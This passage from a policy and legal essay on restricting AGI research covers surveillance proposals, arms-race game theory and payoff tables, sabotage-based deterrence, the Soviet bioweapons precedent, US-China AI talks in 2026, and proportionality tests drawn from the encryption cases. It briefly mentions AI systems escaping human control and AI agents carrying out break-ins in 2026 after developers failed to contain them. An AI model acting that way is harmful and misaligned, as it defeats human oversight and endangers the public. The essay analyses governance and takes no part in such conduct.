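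Some older proposals went much further. In 2012 Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a somewhat superhuman system connected to worldwide surveillance, which would hold back more powerful AI until people understood it better. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that software would monitor for signs of dangerous activity. He offered it as a thought experiment about technologies that let a few people destroy civilisation, not as a policy for AI.

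Surveillance on that scale would produce an enormous number of false accusations. Suppose a screening test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. If ten of 5,000 leading researchers were violators, the test would flag nine of them and about 250 innocent people, few enough for investigators to realistically interview everyone flagged. If 100 of ten million people with some knowledge of AI were violators, it would flag 90 of them and about 500,000 innocent people. Scher suggests that even unreliable lie detectors might help investigators decide where to look, but this is plausible only for the smaller group.

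Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that unrestricted development is the greater danger, because a controllable superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This is a serious argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it carries less weight with someone who thinks it is remote, because the surveillance would begin immediately. It also does not justify every measure on the list. Rewards for whistleblowers and reviews of large training runs would affect relatively few people, whereas a search for every small cluster would intrude on many more and probably still miss some clusters.

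## Rival states and companies

Countries and companies that obey a restriction may fall behind those that don't. This is probably the strongest objection to restricting AGI research, because it applies even if the research is as dangerous as advocates of restriction believe. If a careful country stops work and another finishes it carelessly, the danger remains. The objection is stronger against a ban than against light supervision, which takes up little of developers' time.

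### McGinnis and Miller

McGinnis argued in 2010 that regulating AI research would empower "the worst nations on earth", because military technology depends so heavily on computing power. He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted people to give up the technologies that could lead to strong AI. If the United States alone gave up these technologies, McGinnis thought, rogue states would have more reason to develop them, and the world would lose the protection of the country best placed to keep the peace.

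McGinnis expected a worldwide agreement to fail as well. Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to talk a government out of nuclear weapons, and AI would be harder to police. A bomb needs a large infrastructure, whereas people could do AI research "in a garage". Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to do dangerous research. McGinnis predicted that many would refuse to swear it, that governments would prevent others from keeping it, and that industry would tempt the rest to break it.

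The garage argument is now weak for finished systems but stronger for research, much of which needs only a few chips. The most capable models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which North Korea would struggle to buy or hide. The regimes McGinnis feared most are therefore unlikely to win a race on their own, and the serious rival to the United States is China.

McGinnis may also overstate what a leader loses by slowing down. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) point out that the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, benefited from extensive spying on the American project. A leader that slows down also slows any follower that relies on copying it. The effect is weaker if the follower can make its own discoveries, as Chinese AI developers can.

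The economist James Miller made a more pessimistic argument in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012). In a passage he quotes in a comment on the online discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an American president considers a deal in which the United States and China would monitor each other's AI programmes. The president rejects the idea because each side would set up a fake programme for the other to watch while the real one continued in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize Miller as concluding that every nation would gain from avoiding a race, but that most would probably break a treaty because secret development is so easy.

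In the passage, the Chinese team has only twenty software engineers. A project that needs hundreds of experts and a large data centre is much harder to hide behind a decoy. Miller's argument would be strong again if AI systems took over most of the research.

### Shulman's reply

This pessimism rests partly on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute, questioned that comparison in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), which discusses how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy report his view that AGI could be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual.

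Shulman and Stuart Armstrong later argued that states would gain more from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, so one more nuclear power is an unwelcome but bearable threat to the others. An AI able to improve itself rapidly would endanger every state, either through an accident or by giving its owner military dominance. Gaps of three to eight years separated the first tests of the first five nuclear powers. If AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of only a few months might put its owner many generations of technology ahead, enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely.

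Shulman and Armstrong concede that an AI agreement would also be harder to reach and enforce. Other states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly built a superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore them. There is also little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because it might kill everyone. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere but calculated that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to make that choice.

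Mark Gubrud argued that automation could make countries more self-reliant and so less inclined to cooperate. Shulman, by contrast, thought that machines might help countries cooperate by acting as inspectors with full access to a country's secrets but permission to report only violations. Countries would first have to trust the machines, which may be as hard as trusting each other.

Regulation might also come too late. Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible. Developers might then need little time to finish building it, while arms-control treaties take years to negotiate.

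### When restraint pays

An example shows how McGinnis, Miller and Shulman can all reason correctly and still disagree. Suppose two states can each build a superintelligence or refrain. A state that succeeds safely gains 100 points, and its rival loses 100 because it is at the winner's mercy. In a catastrophe, each state loses 500. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so a safe outcome is worth zero points to each on average, but their haste makes a catastrophe more likely.

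In the first case, the risk of catastrophe is 5% if one state builds and 10% if both do. A state that builds alone can expect 70 points (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500). Each cell lists A's expected result first, then B's.

| Risk of 5% or 10% | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −120, 70 |
| **A builds** | 70, −120 | −50, −50 |

A does better by building whether or not B builds, since it gets 70 rather than 0 if B refrains and −50 rather than −120 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and end up with −50, although both would have preferred that neither build. Miller expected this prisoner's dilemma to defeat attempts at cooperation.

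In the second case, everything stays the same except the risk, which rises to 20% for a lone builder and 30% for a race.

| Risk of 20% or 30% | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −180, −20 |
| **A builds** | −20, −180 | −150, −150 |

Now a state that expects its rival to refrain does best by refraining too, because even winning alone has an expected value of −20. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, as Shulman hoped. But a state that expects its rival to build still prefers to build, since −150 is better than −180. With these numbers, a state should refrain if it trusts its rival enough to put the chance that the rival is building below 40%.

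The change comes when the risk to a lone builder passes one in six, or about 17%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is. McGinnis thought the fear of uncontrollable machines was overblown, so the first table fits his view. Many supporters of a ban would put the risk higher than the figures in the second table. If the risk were 40% for a lone builder and 60% in a race, neither state should build, even if it knew that the other was building.

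Both sides need to believe in the danger. If A accepts the first table and B accepts the second, A will build, and B will build too because it expects A to. Shulman and Armstrong warn that the states most optimistic about the risk, or most careless about it, are the most likely to take the lead.

In the first table, verification has to deter cheating. A state that cheats gets −50 instead of 70 if it is caught early enough for its rival to join the race on equal terms, so refraining becomes the better choice once the chance of early detection exceeds 58%. In the second table, neither state wants to cheat on a rival that refrains, so inspections only have to reassure each that the other isn't building. A fairly weak inspection system might be enough for that, but it would be too weak to deter cheating in the first table.

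### Models of a race

Published models also include the choice of how carefully to build, which the tables leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) assumes that several teams are racing to build the first AI and that each can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

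Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Let *d* be the leader's advantage, *s* its safety level and *e* the enmity between the teams. The trailing team can just overtake by choosing a safety level of *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will overtake whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e* to stay ahead.

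| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Highest safety level the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

A race is safer when the leading team is further ahead and more dangerous when teams are more hostile to one another. Adding teams can also increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to skip safety precautions, while one that doesn't know its position may be more careful. Inspectors should therefore report whether a country is obeying the rules, but reveal as little as possible about how advanced its research is.

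The model assumes that the first AI built determines the whole outcome and that the teams make no agreement. It therefore describes what a treaty would have to prevent, but cannot show that treaties fail. It does count against the idea that a country becomes safer by dropping its own safeguards to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that AI's security problems call for stronger regulation. If both rivals drop their safeguards, neither gains an advantage and both face a greater risk.

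### Rival companies

Companies face the same temptation. Miller expected developers to take more risks as their number grew, because each would reason that somebody else would take the risk anyway. Even without that effect, the overall risk would grow with the number of companies. If each of ten companies independently had a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

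Competition between companies is easier to restrain than competition between states, because one law can bind every company in a country and a court can enforce it. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because competitors might not stop, and a rule covering all of them would have removed that reason. But a national rule shifts the competition from companies to countries, and companies that oppose restrictions can then say the law favours foreign rivals. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* suggests that a race between two governments might be preferable to one among many private developers, since two parties have some chance of making a treaty.

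### What could hold a partial agreement together

An agreement could start without every country if its members controlled technology the others need. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and the United States has limited China's access to such chips since October 2022. Export controls can keep outsiders from overtaking members that have slowed down. They work less well against a large rival, which has a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

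The overall effect of these controls on safety is uncertain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, controls that raised the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.3 would make the race safer if nothing else changed. If they also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 62.5%. A government that wants an agreement could reduce enmity by offering to relax its controls in return for inspections.

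Members could also share the benefits of permitted AI, such as medical models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises help with civilian nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. If each state in the first payoff table gets 30 points from sharing, and a cheat keeps collecting them until it is caught, the chance of early detection needed to deter cheating falls from 58% to 47%. But help with civilian AI may also improve a country's ability to build forbidden systems.

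Sanctions could punish states that break the rules or refuse to join, but they are slow. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite years of pressure. Sanctions would also be expensive to impose on a major economy. When China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals in 2025, carmakers in several countries soon ran short of parts. Sanctions therefore suit small breaches that leave time for a response, such as a late declaration of chips. If states can breach an agreement only in small steps, each can respond in proportion, and both have a reason to protect the relationship. Neither holds if a single breach could win everything, because there would be no later chance to respond.

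### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might instead threaten to sabotage a rival's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, others could covertly sabotage its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position because large AI projects are vulnerable to such attacks.

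This kind of deterrence needs no treaty and little trust, and it might hold while governments negotiate something better. To make it more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree on which responses would follow which acts, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The threat of sabotage is harder to use well than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence about how close it is. A government could start a conflict by mistaking an ordinary commercial training run for a sign that a rival is close to AGI. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

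Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has had mixed results. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret programme. An AI project could respond to sabotage by moving underground or spreading its chips across many sites, which would also make it harder to inspect.

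Between nuclear powers, escalation could be worse than the race. Miller wrote a fictional speech by a president who orders the bombing of Chinese AI laboratories because spies have located them and found that they are a few months ahead. In a more extreme version, the president can't locate the Chinese project and launches a thousand hydrogen bombs, believing that it has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Verification is difficult in this setting because large, visible data centres are easier to inspect but also easier to target, while hidden ones may tempt a frightened government to attack a whole country.

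### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is the strongest precedent against expecting rivals to comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

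In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they had no proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

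Miller's decoy thus has a real counterpart on a huge scale. The programme also gives reason to doubt that informants would soon expose a large secret project. If 30,000 people worked in it for 15 years before the first senior insider defected, that is one defection in 450,000 person-years, far below the 1% a year used in the earlier whistleblower calculation. Many employees did not know the full purpose of their work, and speaking to foreigners was extremely dangerous. A secret AI project in an authoritarian state could use the same methods.

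The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, but nobody could check this, and distrust helped to sustain the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were still working in secret. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. The Soviet case resembles the second payoff table, in which a state keeps building because it wrongly expects its rival to do the same.

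The breach did not change the balance of power, because the United States still had nuclear weapons and had come to believe that biological weapons had little military use. A secret breach of a ban on superintelligence might give the violator a decisive advantage. However, very large training runs need data centres that satellites can find, whereas a plant for growing anthrax can look much like a vaccine factory. The precedent therefore weakens the case for a research ban that relies on promises more than the case for an inspected limit on training.

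### The United States and China in November 2026

President Trump has mostly spoken as if the first payoff table were correct. In late September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but that month he also agreed with President Xi Jinping to set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from the two governments. The American statement calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese statement says "AI". Anyone drafting a treaty on superintelligence would have to specify whether it covered all AI or only superintelligence.

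Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks are meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and let each country alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would limit research, though shared tests could help the two governments reach similar estimates of the danger.

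Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement appeared in no written statement. In 2024, the White House did put in writing a narrower understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

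Trump's position on regulation has softened slightly. After the Shenzhen meeting he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also announced "joint guardrails" and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). VOA reported that at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out a treaty with its own inspectors.

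Competition over chips continues alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Nvidia H200 remains the best AI chip China can buy under licence, and that China has ordered few while it develops its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. He argues that the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese AI models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government that holds this view has little reason to slow its own laboratories, even if it could verify that China was slowing too.

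## Legal tests of proportionality

A government that restricts research may have to defend the restriction in its own courts, whatever rival governments do. Judges in Europe, Canada and many other places use a test called proportionality, which has four parts:

- **Legitimate aim:** does the restriction serve a purpose important enough to limit a right?
- **Suitability:** does it help to achieve that purpose?
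- **Necessity:** would a milder measure do as well?
- **Balance:** is the gain worth the burden?

A restriction has to pass all four parts of the test. The Supreme Court of Canada set out a well-known version in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had found David Oakes with a small quantity of hashish oil, and the law presumed that anyone with illegal drugs meant to sell them unless they proved otherwise. The judges accepted that fighting the drug trade was a legitimate aim, but they struck down the presumption on suitability because possession of a small amount is poor evidence of dealing. A law that presumed everyone with eight AI chips to be building AGI would have the same fault.

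Most restrictions on AGI research would easily pass the first part of the test, since preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim. Suitability is also fairly easy to show, because a measure only has to contribute to its purpose. The harder disputes would be about necessity and balance.

### Necessity and graduated controls

The necessity test provides the main legal argument for graduated controls. If monitoring a line of research would reduce the danger as much as banning it, a ban restricts more freedom for the same result and is unlawful. A government that can only permit research or ban it will often struggle to justify a ban. With intermediate steps, it can choose the mildest one that works and explain to a court why a milder one would not have been enough.

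The hypothetical start-up's agent writes and runs AI code without supervision. Officials could require the agent to run on isolated machines, with a person approving each major change. Before banning the product, they would need a reason to think these conditions would fail, for example that customers could easily remove them.

The argument fails when the milder measure would achieve less. In 1992 the European Community banned snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip. Manufacturers argued that warning labels, quality standards and age limits would be enough. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the ban, reasoning that these alternatives would not have the same preventive effect because they would let a harmful product establish itself on the market. A legislature could make a similar argument about AI training methods, which nobody can withdraw after publication.

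British judges leave a little more room for the milder option. They ask whether the government could have used it without "unacceptably compromising" the objective, so a slightly less effective measure may still be the right one. This wording comes from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), about an Iranian bank that the government had shut out of British financial markets over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court ruled for the bank because the government had singled it out when other Iranian banks posed the same problem. Stopping one AI developer but not its equally advanced competitors would invite the same objection.

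Whether a ban passes the necessity test also depends on how lawmakers describe their aim. If the aim is to reduce the risk from AGI, reviewing research plans may work as well as a ban, but no milder measure will work as well if the aim is to ensure that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Courts usually let legislatures choose the level of protection, so a government could pass the necessity test by stating its aim in absolute terms. The balance test is then the main protection against excessive restrictions.

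Judges also review some laws more closely than others. In 1990 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on giving growth hormones to cattle, and said it would overturn such policy choices only if they were "manifestly inappropriate". It is usually stricter when a law seriously interferes with a fundamental right. Judges might therefore uphold an AI restriction if they treated it as economic policy, but strike it down if they treated it as a limit on scientific freedom.

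### Which rights a restriction burdens

Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "scientific research shall be free of constraint". Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights, but a limit must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be proportionate and necessary, and serve either a recognised public interest or the rights of other people. A ban on a few training methods would probably leave the essence of scientific freedom intact. A ban on all machine-learning research would be harder to defend. Because a limit needs a basis in law, researchers must also be able to work out what it forbids, which is difficult if the rule depends on whether their work would "materially advance toward ASI".

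The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, but it binds national governments only when they carry out EU law. Courts would mainly test a purely national ban against the country's own constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

European courts have enforced academic freedom but have also accepted limits on research. In 2020 the Court of Justice found that Hungary had violated Article 13 by imposing legal conditions on foreign universities that drove most of the Central European University's teaching out of Budapest. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, rejecting a claim that they violated the freedom of research. It held that lawmakers could act while the technology's long-term effects were still uncertain. That reasoning would help a government defend supervision of AGI research, although the German rules did not amount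 to a ban.

Companies would also rely on their freedom to conduct a business and their right to property, since a compute cap makes expensive chips less useful. Monitoring would also interfere with privacy. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. A rule that inspectors must screen everything AI models write would have a similar weakness. Restrictions would also affect patients and others who might have benefited from the research, though they would find it harder to bring a case.

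American courts have no general proportionality test. They first decide whether a law restricts speech. An ordinary limit on business that does not restrict speech usually needs only a rational basis, which is easy to show. A law that restricts speech needs a much stronger justification, and the standard depends on the kind of restriction. As Mark and Scher explain, a law that targets particular content faces "strict scrutiny", which means the government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A law that applies regardless of content must be substantially related to an important interest, but need not be the least restrictive option.

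In America, the argument for milder measures is therefore strongest against laws that single out ideas and much weaker against laws that regulate machines. Even under strict scrutiny, a milder alternative counts against a law only if it would work. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down limits on indecent material online, explaining that such a burden on speech is unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives would be "at least as effective".

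Mark and Scher think a danger need not be imminent to count as compelling. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two groups on its terrorism list, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect judges to find AI's help with biological weapons a more convincing danger than loss of control over AI, which some courts may consider too abstract.

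### The encryption cases

The United States has tried before to stop software methods from spreading. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. For decades the government classed it as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and a senior official warned in court that terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide theirs. But academics had been publishing their own powerful encryption methods since 1976, and by the 1990s banks and online shops needed encryption too.

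Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, designed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in English instructions and in source code (program text that people can read) that filled fewer than four printed pages. When he asked whether he could publish, the State Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it in any of the three forms. "Export" included putting it where foreigners could read it.

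Bernstein sued in February 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code was speech, and that December she ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. By then President Clinton had moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its rules exempted printed code but required a licence to export the same code on a disk or over the internet. This made the controls easy to get around, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned books containing the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt it without breaking American law.

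Patel struck down the Commerce Department's rules in August 1997, and a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. It found three faults in the rules:

- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard.
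- They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline.
- An applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

The government argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine. The majority replied that code's practical function does not remove the protection for what it expresses. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine because most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it.

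The decision lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the court agreed and withdrew its opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules and the judges sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

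Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 officials told him that four of his five programs fell under export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence for the electronic version. A district judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional.

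The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. National security could outweigh free speech, provided the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and the rule would materially reduce them. The court sent the case back for a decision on the amended rules, so Junger did not win outright.

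The government began relaxing its controls before the appeals courts ruled. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the government eased limits on some encryption in 1998, and in September 1999 announced that companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review. Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft rules, and the final version of January 2000 loosened the controls further. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) allowed people to export freely available source code without a prior review. In 2002 its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), still required a 30-day review before companies exported some strong mass-market products.

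Commercial pressure probably contributed as much to this change as the lawsuits did. The *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn and binds no court, though people often cite it as the case that established code as speech. *Junger* is still binding in four states, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether code is speech.

### Publishing methods and training models

A ban on publishing AI methods would resemble the government's attempt to license Snuffle. The judges in *Bernstein* thought Snuffle's English instructions were even closer to the core of free speech than its code. They also considered stopping the flow of scientific ideas far more objectionable than controlling encryption products, and a paper on a cheaper way to train models consists mostly of ideas.

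The MIRI draft agreement has some of the faults the Ninth Circuit found, because its Research Controls division would have similarly wide discretion over what to prohibit. An American law carrying out the agreement would need precise criteria, a deadline for each decision and an appeal to a judge. With these safeguards, a court might uphold a system in which researchers apply for permission to publish, but the safeguards would not be enough for a flat ban on publication, which the government could justify only by showing direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

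That standard is very hard to meet. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Another newspaper then printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court had ruled. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known, but a paper on efficient training harms nobody until someone else uses the method to build a dangerous system and then misuses it or loses control of it. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make the danger less speculative, but they happened because developers failed to contain their models, not because anyone published a method.

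The encryption cases leave much more room for limits on training. The Ninth Circuit stressed that it did not treat all software as expression. It contrasted encryption licences with building permits, which involve little danger of censorship even though an official could misuse one to stop a newspaper from building a printing plant. A compute cap resembles a building code because it depends on the number of operations, not on what a model writes. Later courts have upheld controls on software because of what it does, including export limits on a program that simulates nuclear reactors.

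Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that people write to train a model but not the resulting weights, which mean nothing to a human reader. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect it. But the judges expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any, so the status of weights is more open than Mark and Scher suggest.

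Developers could also argue that a limit on training indirectly limits speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers, and a cap that applied only to language models might look similar. A narrower restriction is therefore not always legally safer. A cap on every large training run, including those for protein models and self-driving cars, would stop more harmless work but would be easier to defend as a rule about machines rather than speech.

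### Precaution

The four tests are hard to apply when nobody knows how likely the harm is. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. Governments adopted a cautious version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

In February 2000 the European Commission published guidelines on how the EU should use the principle. Officials should first evaluate the available science as fully as possible and find reasonable grounds for concern. Any measures they then take should meet six criteria:

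- They are proportionate to the chosen level of protection, which should not be zero risk.
- They treat comparable cases alike.
- They are consistent with earlier measures in similar fields.
- They follow from a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.
- Officials review them as the evidence changes.
- They make clear who has to produce the missing evidence.

The Commission accepted that a total ban might be an excessive response to some risks and the only possible response to others. Its criteria would favour a pause with an expiry date over a permanent ban, because the date forces a review. The requirement to treat comparable cases alike counts against exempting military laboratories that do the same research as companies. Making developers prove that their systems are safe, as drug companies must for new medicines, would settle who has to produce the evidence,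 but it would also stop any research whose safety nobody yet knows how to prove.

European judges allow precaution on incomplete evidence, but not on speculation alone. In 1998 the EU banned the antibiotic virginiamycin from animal feed for fear that it would breed bacteria resistant to human medicines, although the EU's scientific advisers had concluded that it posed no immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, challenged the ban and lost in 2002, but the court said that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified it. A government could use expert surveys and recent accidents to help show that the risk from AGI is more than hypothetical. Opponents would reply that the step from a hacking agent to human extinction is still theoretical.

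The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. A government that must avoid any action that might cause serious harm could not permit AGI research, because a system might escape human control, and could not ban it, because a ban might prevent cures for fatal diseases or let a hostile state take the lead. People who believe that the principle supports their side usually notice only some of the risks. The version in the Rio Declaration largely avoids this objection, but only because it requires so little. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that precaution gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks.

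Several writers have proposed narrower versions of the precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. Sunstein would take special precautions against the worst outcomes when nobody can assign probabilities to them, while still counting the precautions' costs and the new risks they create. The statistician Nassim Taleb and his colleagues (2014) would keep the principle for irreversible harms that could spread through a whole system. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) would apply it when the threat is realistic, reliable probabilities are lacking, some options could end in an unacceptable outcome, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.

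AGI fits the first three of Gardiner's conditions reasonably well, if one accepts the threat as realistic. Whether it meets the last is doubtful, because someone with an incurable illness may care a great deal about what a superintelligence could discover. The narrower versions also give no clear answer if both banning and allowing the research could lead to catastrophe. McGinnis hoped that AI would help governments deal with other disasters, and if he was right, a ban would leave people more exposed to them. Supporters of a ban would have to argue that the danger from AGI is much greater or more permanent.

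Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their ability to regulate before deciding how strict to be. They recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of advanced models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. These measures would easily pass the necessity test, since they burden AI companies little and milder options are hardly possible. But they do not stop any research by themselves. Winter and Bullock also assume that the benefits of advanced AI will probably outweigh its risks, and someone who rejects that assumption will want restrictions sooner.

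### Four measures compared

The table applies the European test to four measures. "Disputed" marks answers that depend on facts that informed people disagree about. All four have a legitimate aim, unless a court finds that lawmakers were really trying to protect favoured companies from competition.

| Measure | Legitimate aim | Suitability | Necessity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of research plans | Yes | Disputed: reviewers may not recognise dangerous work | Probably passes: voluntary disclosure would miss developers who refuse | Probably passes if low-risk work can start quickly |
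| Grant refusal | Yes | Disputed: private funders may pay instead | Doubtful: a grant with safety conditions may do as well | Probably passes: the researcher may still do the work |
| Two-year compute cap | Yes | Disputed: better methods may make up for the missing compute | Disputed: licences for large training runs may do as well | Disputed: depends on the risk and on what safety researchers achieve in two years |
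| Criminal ban on research | Yes | Disputed: small experiments are hard to detect | Disputed: review and a compute cap may be enough | Disputed: depends on the risk and on how much useful research stops |

The measures are hard to rank by severity. A review covers everyone but lets most work continue, whereas a grant refusal affects only the applicant but may end the project of a university team with no other funds. A legal challenge to a refusal would rarely reach the balance test, because nobody has a right to a particular grant.

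When the facts are disputed, the result may depend on who has to prove them. European governments normally have to justify limiting a right, which makes the criminal ban the hardest measure to defend. Its supporters would need evidence that review and a compute cap could not contain the danger. The most convincing evidence would be that those measures had been tried and had failed, but if the failure produced an uncontrollable system, the ban would come too late. A court that accepted this argument would have to let the government act on a prediction, and would then have good reason to require a narrow definition of the crime and a date by which the legislature must vote on the ban again.

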